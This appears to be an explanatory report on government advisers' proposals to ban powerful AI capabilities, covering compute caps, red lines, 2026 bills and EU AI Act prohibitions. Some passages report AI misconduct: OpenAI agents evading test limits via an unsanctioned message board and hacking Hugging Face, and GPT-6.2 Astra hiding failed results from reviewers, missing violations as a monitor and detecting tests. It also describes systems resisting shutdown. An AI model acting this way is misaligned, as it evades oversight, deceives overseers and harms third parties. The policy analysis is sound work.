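# Proposals by government advisers to ban powerful AI capabilities, and which capabilities a ban could target

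## What does it mean to ban an AI capability?

A capability-based AI ban would make it illegal to build, possess or run a system with a specified ability, whatever its owner wants it for. Since 2023, several government advisers have said that some very capable systems may need such a ban, and in 2026 legislators introduced bills for one in the US Congress and the UK Parliament.

In June 2023, Marc Warner, a member of the UK's AI Council, said in the BBC's *Powerful artificial intelligence ban possible, government adviser warns* that governments might at some point decide that "enough is enough" and ban algorithms "above a certain complexity or a certain amount of compute". Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. The council was a committee of outside experts that advised the UK government, and Warner also headed the British AI company Faculty.

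Warner distinguished narrow AI, which does one job such as translating text or looking for cancers in medical images, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most kinds of mental work. He thought governments could regulate narrow AI like existing technology, but that AGI needed different rules. He argued that people dominate the planet mainly because of their intelligence, and that nobody could give "a good scientific justification" for why a system as smart as people, or smarter, should be safe. He said there was a risk, though not a certainty, that such a system would be terrible, and that this risk called for at least strong limits on compute. He said governments, not technology companies, should decide whether to impose a ban.

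He gave a longer version that November in a public lecture, *Human Led Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In its central example, Warner sends a robot out for coffee. When he tells it to be quick, it smashes the door, and when he tells it to spare the door, it steps on the cat. Each new instruction leaves out something a person would have taken for granted, and nobody yet knows how to write down a goal that includes all these assumptions. A very powerful system with a slightly wrong goal would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it could not reach its goal while off.

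This is an argument about the burden of proof, and its premise has held up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a review of the science with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that computer scientists still cannot give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. The same is true of models already on sale, so the premise alone is not enough to decide where a ban should begin. Warner's conclusions in the lecture were less definite than his remark to the BBC. He wanted fast progress in a "green zone" of AI that people understand and control, and caution in a "red zone" where they do not. He doubted that a state which struggled to regulate housing and energy would regulate AI well. He also left open whether tighter regulation or open, step-by-step development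 was safer.

Warner wasn't speaking for the Council either. Its members sat as individuals, according to the UK government's page *AI Council*, and its collective advice was different. The Council's April 2023 briefing, *The UK foundation models opportunity*, followed up its earlier call for rapid government action to build national capability in large general-purpose models. Warner also had a commercial stake. His firm, Faculty, described itself as OpenAI's only technical partner for helping customers deploy ChatGPT and other OpenAI products safely. Strict limits on the most capable models could have hurt OpenAI, while more worry about safety could have brought Faculty work, so it is hard to say whether his stake gave him more reason to support such limits or to oppose them.

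The Council met for the last time on 21 June 2023, about three weeks after the interview, and Warner attended. The published minutes (AI Council, 2023) cover regulators' ability to keep pace, risks to democratic processes and safety research, but don't mention prohibition. Members' fixed terms were ending, and the government invited them to join a wider pool of advisers, as the minister Paul Scully told Parliament in *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023). Safety research went to a new taskforce with £100 million of public money. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, agreed to give up personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023). The consulting company Accenture finished buying Faculty in March 2026, and Warner was to become Accenture's chief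 technology officer, as UKTN reported in *Faculty founder named Accenture CTO after acquisition* (2026).

Governments also take advice from consultants whom departments pay to study a question, and from state institutes that test models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which grew out of Hogarth's taskforce. Some of these advisers recommend policies and others only report findings (Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations), but ministers and legislators decide whether to prohibit anything.

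### How a model comes by its abilities

Banning an ability is harder because engineers do not install abilities one at a time. A general-purpose model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer's computers feed it text with a word missing, such as Warner's example, "a dog has four ___". If the model predicts "eyes", the training program compares that with the real word, "legs", and shifts the weights slightly to make "legs" more likely next time. The program repeats this over an enormous number of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model with selected examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

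Developers don't choose which abilities a model will gain when they train it to guess missing words. To guess well, the model has to learn grammar, many facts and some ways of solving problems. Developers cannot always predict which abilities will emerge, as Bengio and colleagues note, so they find out by testing the finished model.

Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a clear case of a model gaining a skill that its developer did not directly train it for. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, its skill at attacking software arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour, not from training on security tasks. In the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles. No model had solved any puzzles at that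 level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to capture the whole of the institute's mock corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Capturing the network takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours.

Results like these show only the minimum a model can do. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the institute's limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. The institute at first reported that the model could not finish a second simulation, of an industrial control system. It later found that the version Anthropic gave to outside users could finish that one too, in three of ten attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Researchers have also seen models perform worse in tests than they can elsewhere. Specialists call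 drawing out a model's best performance elicitation, and a law about what a system "can do" has to specify how much elicitation counts.

The terms for the most capable AI are less exact than the test scores. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the label moves to newer systems. Superintelligence means AI that surpasses people in nearly all kinds of mental work. Warner placed it on a chart with two axes, capability and generality. A chess computer is highly capable but has almost no generality, since it cannot tell a cat from a dog. A superintelligence would be at least as general as a person and much more capable. AGI has no agreed test. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's new model, Astra, might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent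 AI* (2026).

Compute is easier to measure than ability. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps such as adding two numbers, and a developer can estimate the total before training starts. That explains why Warner chose compute, although it is only loosely related to ability.

### What a ban has to specify

The word "ban" can mean several things. Bengio and colleagues observe that people draw "red lines" for AI around capabilities, impacts or types of use. A use-based ban forbids a purpose, such as scoring citizens, and leaves the same software legal for everything else. A capability-based ban applies to the system even if nobody has misused it yet.

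The drafter must then choose which acts to forbid. The bill that American legislators Sanders and Casar proposed in September 2026, summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would bar anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. A ban on public release alone would let a company keep using a forbidden system internally, and leading companies already have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell. A ban on possession matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because copies survive after the developer withdraws the original. A ban on funding would apply to investors before a system exists.

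Banning the development of a capability is awkward because developers discover what a model can do by testing it, so a company might learn that it had broken the law only after training was over. A legislature could require tests at intervals during training, or forbid something measurable beforehand, such as using more than a set amount of compute. It could also require a remedy after training. Sanders and Casar would have a new federal agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

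There is also the matter of how long the prohibition lasts and what would end it:

| Form | What makes the system legal again | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | The legislature repeals the law | Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence |
| Pause | A stated condition comes about | Their pause on advanced AI until a new regulator has rules and a review process |
| Licence | The developer passes a check | Senator Josh Hawley's bill of 2025, S. 2938 |

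Hawley's bill would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced AI system without complying with a federal testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. In his lecture, Warner cited older precedents for this approach. The builder of a nuclear power station must show in advance that the design is safe, and a drug company must put a medicine through clinical trials before selling it. He also gave the critics' reply that nuclear rules have kept a safer source of power from replacing coal, and that some patients die while a useful drug waits for approval.

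A licence requirement or a pause can have the same effect as a permanent ban. Suppose a licence required scientific proof that a system as capable as people was safe. If Warner is right that nobody can supply such proof, the requirement would keep AGI out until the science changed. A pause would do the same if nobody could meet the condition for ending it. So the standard of evidence in a bill can matter more than whether the bill is called a ban or a pause.

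### One ability under two rules

For a model that finds flaws in software, a use-based rule might prohibit using AI to break into a computer without its owner's permission. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, could still search its own code with such a model, as it has done with Mythos Preview, but a thief who ran the same search on a bank's systems to rob it would be breaking the law.

The two searches can look identical. When someone asks a model to find the weak point in a piece of code, the request alone doesn't show who owns the code or what the person will do next. Anthropic deals with this by sorting requests by risk, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the company's own report on the model. It classes looking for flaws as "dual use", because the purpose is often harmless. It classes writing an exploit, a working method of attack, as "high risk dual use", and plans to block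 most such requests in future generally released models with strong cyber abilities. This blocking works while the model stays on the developer's computers, but someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can remove the filter. The use-based rule can then only punish break-ins after they happen.

A capability-based rule would act earlier, by forbidding anyone to build, hold or run a model that can find serious flaws in software. On the evidence Epoch AI collected, this wording would cover far too many models. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and the security company AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw, and their lead maintainer saw no sign that it searched better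 than older tools. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) makes a similar objection to the Sanders and Casar bill, arguing that by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

Wording the rule around exploits would draw a sharper line. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security tests, mostly of attack skills, and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. But a ban on writing exploits would take the ability away from defenders as well as attackers. A model that can write a working exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real, which seems to be part of why Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models including this one did a year's worth of its penetration testing in under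 three weeks.

Anthropic chose a policy between the two rules. Its researchers were most worried that the model could turn software flaws into complete attacks, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026), so the company held back a general release. It instead gave access to a group of large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software first. In law, this would be a capability-based ban with licences for defenders, and a public body would have to decide who counts as a defender. In this case Anthropic decided, an arrangement Warner had told the BBC he did not want for a ban.

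## Which government advisers have called for prohibitions, and which have advised against them?

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed a 52-member High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence to write ethics guidelines. Two of its members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger of the University of Mainz and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning specialist at the online retailer Zalando, drafted the group's "red lines", or proposed prohibitions. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state and, in principle, AI that people can no longer understand and control.

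Metzinger described what happened to the list in *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019), published in the Berlin newspaper Der Tagesspiegel. The group's chair, former Nokia president Pekka Ala-Pietilä, gently asked him to take out the phrase "non-negotiable". Industry members, and others who wanted a more positive document, then insisted on removing the words "red lines". The April 2019 guidelines use the term "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger blamed the group's membership, which by his count included only four ethicists, though he still thought the guidelines were the best in the world.

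This is one participant's account, but the outcome for the items on his list is public. In a second report, in June 2019, the group did recommend banning one use of AI, the mass scoring of individuals, and the EU later put a version of that ban into law. AI that people cannot understand or control, which is a kind of system rather than a use, never became a prohibited category.

### Requests to ban powerful systems

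Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, sat on the Canadian government's Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence. In July 2023 he gave evidence to a US Senate subcommittee. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) lists "banning powerful AI systems that are not convincingly safe" among the steps open to governments.

Bengio's reason was that nobody can write down everything a goal should include, the problem Warner illustrated with the coffee robot. He compared such a goal to a supplier contract, whose loopholes people usually close only after someone has exploited them. That is tolerable with an ordinary supplier because the damage is limited and the next contract can be better. A system more capable than people might do irreparable damage through the first loophole it found, so Bengio thought governments should act before such a system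 existed. He acknowledged a lot of uncertainty about the most extreme risks and said he leaned towards prudence because the possible harm was so large.

The scope of his ban depends on the meaning of "powerful", which he did not define in that request. He also told the senators that no advanced system of the time was demonstrably safe against loss of control, so the ban would have covered the leading models of 2023 if they counted as powerful, and no existing model if the threshold were set higher. In September 2023 the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a milder proposal, a framework in which an independent body would license developers of advanced models. Hawley's 2025 bill, with its compulsory testing programme, continues that approach.

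Gladstone AI, a four-person firm that briefed officials on AI, made a more exact proposal. In 2022 the US State Department gave it a $250,000 contract to study the security risks of advanced systems. Its staff spoke to more than 200 people, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. *Defense in Depth* (2024), by Edouard Harris, Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall, recommended that Congress make it illegal to train a model with more than a set amount of compute. A new federal agency would choose the limit. The report's example was a level just above the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, the leading models at the time. Developers would also need a permit to train and release models above a second, lower level. The report also called on the government to urgently consider a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models, with prison as a possible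 penalty.

Their reasons were that someone could turn such a system into a weapon and that its developers could lose control of it. They thought competition made both more likely, since a company that stopped to improve its security would fall behind. They also thought a legal cap on training would slow all the companies at once.

The government did not take up the idea. A State Department official told CNN that the report did not represent the government's views. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt a ceiling on training. He pointed out that existing policy used compute levels to decide who had to report to the government and did not outlaw anything. President Trump revoked the order that required this reporting in January 2025.

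### Lists of red lines

Other advisers have tried to agree on which abilities or acts to rule out. In Beijing in March 2024, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists, signed a statement with five red lines. The signatories included Bengio and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who chairs the expert committee that advises China's government on AI governance.

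| Red line | What the signatories ruled out | What the wording limits |
|---|---|---|
| Self-copying and self-improvement | AI able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help | An ability |
| Power-seeking | AI that takes actions to increase its own power unduly | Conduct |
| Weapons | AI that makes it substantially easier to design weapons of mass destruction | An effect on the user |
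| Cyberattack | AI able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial loss | An ability |
| Deception | AI able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about the other four | An ability |

The mixture of wordings matters because an inspector can look for evidence of forbidden conduct but has to test for a forbidden ability. The cyberattack line shows how quickly a rule about ability can start to affect real products. When the scientists wrote it, no model could solve expert-level hacking puzzles. In July 2026, OpenAI agents got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Whether the agents crossed the Beijing line depends on how much damage counts as "serious", for which the signatories gave no figure.

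At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds at which AI risks would be severe, but they did not agree to forbid systems that crossed those thresholds. They listed the ability to evade human oversight and the ability to replicate without permission among the possible sources of such risks.

More than 200 people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced at the United Nations in September 2025. They asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers gave examples of what to prohibit but left the final list to governments. Some examples are uses of AI, such as putting it in command of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance and passing it off as a person. Others concern the system itself, such as copying itself without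 authorisation or being impossible to switch off. The signatories who have advised governments include Bengio and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers. Former leaders also signed, including Mary Robinson of Ireland and Enrico Letta of Italy.

Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, responded within days, telling the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

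A month later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the project has "strong public buy-in" (quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing*). Bengio signed again. Other signatories included Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser; Steve Bannon, President Trump's former chief strategist; and Mike Mullen, who was the US president's senior military adviser as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

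Both conditions must hold, so a superintelligence that every expert thought safe would still be illegal if the public did not want it. This goes beyond Warner and Bengio's burden-of-proof argument because it leaves the decision to build such a system to the public, whatever experts conclude. The signatories did not say who would declare a consensus or how a government would measure buy-in. A legislature could settle both points, for example by requiring a vote, but its choice would determine whether the ban could ever end.

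### What governments asked for in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face brought heads of government into the discussion. On 21 September 2026, a group led by Finland and Norway published a joint declaration, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It first describes AI's promise for science and the economy, then discusses systems that had recently circumvented testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. In *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission among the signatories. The Future of Life Institute's president put the number of countries at 22.

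These leaders wanted mandatory testing of frontier models, shared reporting of incidents and possibly a UN-backed institution to oversee the technology, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Mandatory testing can support a ban, since a regulator could refuse a system that failed, but it isn't a ban by itself. The campaigner Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the declaration and asked every country to go further. He wanted companies to need a licence to develop a system and another to release it, criminal liability for executives and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. His colleague Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, asked for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement.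 President Trump, speaking at the UN the day after the declaration, rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

The UK's AI Security Institute added its warning two months later. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer and an adviser to the then prime minister, Keir Starmer, had already expressed concern about the speed of change. She said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that she was kept up at night by how fast the technology moved compared with the governments that had to respond.

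On 29 November the institute's director and its director of research wrote to Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, about the problem. Their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) gave two kinds of evidence. One was how much AI research AI now does. Anthropic told the institute that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI valued its researchers' use of AI agents in September at about twice what it paid those researchers, not counting shares. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates that models are now improving about twice as fast as before because AI helps with the research, according to the German blog post *#waskannschonpassieren* (ai-monitor, 2026).

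The other evidence concerned supervision. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, as a monitor of other AI systems. Companies increasingly give this job to AI because people can't read everything their agents do. Astra missed known safety violations in 19% of the records it reviewed, and in 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning, which should have helped. Faisal reports that Astra also hid failed results from reviewers and, in 85% of test runs, suspected that someone was examining it. That suspicion weakens every other test of the model, because a system that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

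The two directors concluded that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but they wrote that they "remain highly uncertain". They said more firmly that they knew of no method for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way" (quoted by Self (2026) in *Burnham*). Nobody outside the companies has audited their figures on how much research AI does. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, also notes that people still set research priorities and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

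Neither Self nor Faisal reports any request for a prohibition in the letter. Leaving one out would fit the institute's usual role. The government said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the institute's first report on trends in frontier AI was "not intended to make policy recommendations". Still, the point about timing matters for anyone who wants a ban. If proof of danger will arrive only once the acceleration has begun, a government can either wait for it and act late, or act sooner on evidence that its own advisers call highly uncertain.

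Burnham published the letter on 30 November and told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". He asked other countries to agree on four "guardrails", which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
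- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves good ends such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these is a ban. Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt them in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency. He acknowledged that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit that November, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December 2026. In Britain, he set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and pointed to £500 million in the Budget for frontier AI testing, cyber defence and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

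The guardrail on control could be much stricter than it looks. De Zoete and Burnikell told Burnham that nobody can ensure that a model acts as its developers intend. If the G20 made "AI does what we want" a legal condition for running a system, and an inspector applied it strictly, no frontier model would pass. If the G20 treated it only as a general aim, it would forbid nothing. How strict the compact is will depend on the standards that the institute writes.

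### The argument from lost benefits

Daniel Castro, a vice-president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that takes money from technology companies, argues that a ban would deprive people of medical advances and economic growth. This objection has the widest appeal, and governments share its premise. In the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), the signatories describe responsible AI as an unprecedented driver of "economic, scientific, and social progress".

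In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive says he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years (Amodei, 2026). He notes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. On this view, delay harms people, even if nobody can identify them in advance.

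A rough calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Cancer kills about ten million people a year. Suppose that superintelligence would end those deaths and that a ban put this off for five years. The ban would then cost 50 million lives. About eight billion people are alive today, so it would save as many lives as it cost if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by about 0.6 percentage points:

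50 million ÷ 8 billion ≈ 0.6%

Someone who thinks that the risk of extinction from superintelligence is 10%, and that five years of safety research would halve it, should favour the ban by a wide margin, but someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should oppose it. Counting other diseases and faster economic growth strengthens the case against delay, while counting future generations makes preventing extinction more important. The answer depends on a probability that nobody knows how to measure and on whether the delay would make the system safer, so neither side can settle the matter by pointing to the benefits alone.

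Supporters of a ban also argue that the benefits don't require the forbidden system. Aguirre wants to keep "controllable AI tools" that cure diseases and drive discovery, and Warner similarly distinguished narrow medical systems from AGI. This is a good defense of a ban on superintelligence alone, which would leave today's models legal, but a weaker defense of the Gladstone proposal, which would have stopped general-purpose models at roughly their 2024 level. Many of the scientific uses since then have come from larger general models of the kind that a ceiling on training would have prevented.

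Amodei takes a position between the two camps. He writes that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian governments, and that building it too fast is reckless. In September 2026 he concluded that developers should improve their models' abilities more slowly, so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up. Patients would lose less from a slowdown than from a permanent ban, though the developer of an existing system may see little difference between a slowdown and a pause.

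### The argument from concentrated power

Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI policy in 2025 and then joined the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that a ban on superintelligence could produce the outcome its supporters should fear most. According to Marketing AI Institute, he reasons that the Statement would keep the ban in place until scientists agree that superintelligence will be safe, but scientists can't establish that about a system nobody has built. Someone in an approved institution would therefore need permission to build or at least study it, while everyone else was shut out.

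Governments would run that institution, alone or as a consortium. They already have armies, police and what Ball calls "a monopoly on legitimate violence", and the ban would also give them a monopoly on the most powerful technology. Ball calls this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence", though he does not defend the present race between a few private companies as ideal. Courts, competitors and the state could restrain a company that had a superintelligence, but citizens would have little protection against a state that had one.

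The argument is strongest against a ban that its supporters expect to lift. If they would accept a permanent ban, nobody needs an approved laboratory and no monopoly arises. Supporters who hope for a safe superintelligence one day have to explain where the evidence will come from. It might come from theory and weaker systems, much as engineers assess a nuclear power station before anyone builds it, but AI doesn't yet have anything comparable to the well-tested physics of reactors.

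Bengio partly anticipated the problem in 2023, when he proposed that research into defences against rogue AI take place in "several highly secure and decentralized laboratories operating under multilateral oversight", so that no single government or company would control it. This would spread power more widely than a single institution would and give each participating country a reason to watch the others. Ball's point still partly holds, because the laboratories would need dangerous knowledge that the public did not have, and governments would still oversee them.

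In August 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency since that January, wrote on X that the "doomer narratives were wrong". He described them as claims that a leading model would soon improve itself until it left its rivals far behind and became a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he argued, several American companies had models with similar abilities, and people still had to give the models context and check their work. He took this as a sign that competition would keep power divided, a protection that a ban could undo. Sacks also worried that regulation would slow America in its race with China.

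The evidence since then supports half of his case, since several companies still compete at the frontier and none has a monopoly. His claim that people do the directing looks much weaker now, if Anthropic's figure of 26% is roughly right. Bengio's argument for a ban also doesn't depend on a single company winning. If developers don't know how to make a very capable system follow its intended goal, five competing companies could lose control of five such systems. Competition limits what a company's owners can do with an obedient system, but it also gives each company a reason to spend less time checking whether its system is obedient.

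### Advisers with something to sell

Many of the people who advise governments on AI have worked for AI companies, own stakes in them or hope to sell to them. Metzinger thought this was why his red lines disappeared. In Britain, the issue reached Parliament in September 2026 over the investor Matt Clifford. He had advised the prime minister on AI and written the government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). Its fifty recommendations cover areas such as data centres, skills and wider use of AI, and none of them would prohibit powerful systems. Clifford also chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, much of it in AI. Anthropic then hired him for a global lobbying role, and he intended to keep chairing ARIA.

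Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology, wrote to the minister for AI that Clifford's holding posts at both ARIA and Anthropic "creates a clear conflict of interest". In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asks what assessment the government made before it allowed this, how it would prevent valuable information from ARIA's research from reaching Anthropic, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having him step out of certain decisions. Her complaint is about ARIA, and she does not allege that Anthropic's interests shaped his earlier advice. But a government adviser who might later work for an AI company has a reason, perhaps one he doesn't notice, to avoid recommending that the state close its business down.

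In the same letter, Onwurah asked whether voluntary promises by AI companies were still enough after the attack on Hugging Face, or whether the government was considering new legal requirements. A minister deciding this would naturally consult people with inside knowledge of the companies, who are also the most likely to have a stake in the answer.

American opponents of regulation also have financial interests at stake. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks, a venture capitalist, had kept interests in hundreds of companies with ties to AI while he shaped federal AI policy. He denied any conflict of interest, and the White House had given him ethics waivers. In October 2025, Sacks had accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain rules that would hurt smaller rivals. Economists call this regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own regulation and uses it to keep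 out competitors.

The accusation that a company's advice is self-serving is plausible for a licence, which a large company can afford and a start-up may not. Krasodomski (2026) made a related point in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the foreign-policy institute Chatham House. He wanted readers to take Anthropic's warnings seriously, but not as cover for entrenching American laboratories. The accusation is less plausible for a ban on the most capable systems, which would first affect the companies closest to building them. Anthropic would gain from a rule that stopped only the rivals just behind it, but lose if the rule stopped Anthropic too. To judge whether a company's advice is self-serving, readers can therefore check where the proposed limit would fall relative to the company's own models.

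Even advisers without shares or job offers depend on the companies for facts. The figures on AI-led research in the letter to Burnham came from OpenAI and Anthropic, because no outsider can observe how their staff work. Two days before he addressed MPs, Burnham spoke to Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and asked them what governments should be doing. Aguirre notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council in September. A government that wanted to ban a capability would currently have to ask the companies which of them were close to it.

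## Why do existing prohibitions cover uses of AI and not abilities?

The best-known AI prohibitions in force are in Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that the EU amended in July 2026. The article now has ten entries, two of them new. The table condenses the wording in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

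| Practice | What makes it illegal |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people | Effect: it distorts a decision in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm |
| Exploiting someone's age, disability or social or economic situation | Effect: the same kind of distortion and harm |
| Making realistic intimate images of an identifiable person | Purpose or foreseeable effect: the images appear without that person's explicit consent |
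| Making child sexual abuse material | Purpose or foreseeable effect: the system produces such material |
| Social scoring | Effect: people suffer treatment that is disproportionate or unrelated to the original data |
| Predicting whether someone will commit a crime | Purpose: judging that risk from profiling or personality alone |
| Collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV | Purpose: building a facial recognition database |
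| Inferring emotions | Setting: workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Sorting individuals by biometric data | Purpose: inferring race, politics, religion, union membership or sexuality |
| Identifying people remotely in public in real time | Setting and purpose: police work, outside three exceptions such as searching for abduction victims |

The Act forbids both supplying and using a system for the first nine, but only using one for the last. The article doesn't make any ability illegal by itself, so the same software can be legal for one use and illegal for another. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a shop that puts up a notice may use cameras to read its customers' emotions and aim advertisements at them, but it may not read its staff's emotions to see who is unhappy.

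The two new entries, on intimate images and child abuse material, come closest to banning an ability. In late December 2025 Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, gained picture-editing functions, and users made and shared huge numbers of sexualised fakes of women and girls (Seck and Maier, 2026, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain*). Regulators could investigate X almost immediately under older laws on online platforms and personal data, but the new ban did not take effect until 2 December 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*), about eleven months after the scandal. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

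AlgorithmWatch (2026), an organisation that campaigns on automated systems, had urged legislators to ban only image generators that lacked reasonable safeguards. The final text does roughly that. A developer breaks the law by releasing a system intended for the forbidden images, or a general image system that lacks adequate safeguards and whose design, training or "capabilities" make such images a foreseeable and repeatable result. A business that uses someone else's system breaks the law only if it uses the system to make such material.

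The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), states that the ban should not prevent companies from "developing the technical capabilities" to make or alter images. A system's abilities count against its developer only if the developer releases it without safeguards. A legislature could apply the same rule to other abilities, for instance by letting a company release a model that writes software exploits only if its safeguards reliably stop attackers. The rule would help less against loss of control, because no safeguard against it is yet known to be adequate.

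### A legal category defined by ability

The AI Act sorts models by ability, but it uses these categories to impose duties, not bans. It defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Some of these models have "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. With this definition, legislators don't have to list abilities, and the standard rises as models improve. It couldn't serve as a ban, because it would outlaw the best models of any year, however weak they were.

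According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model enters the category if benchmarks and other technical tools show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its abilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and it considers factors such as the number of parameters and the size and quality of the training data, listed in SpringLex's *Annex XIII*. The Act also presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. According to *Recital 112*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, developers can know before training that a model will qualify because they have to reserve that much compute well ahead.

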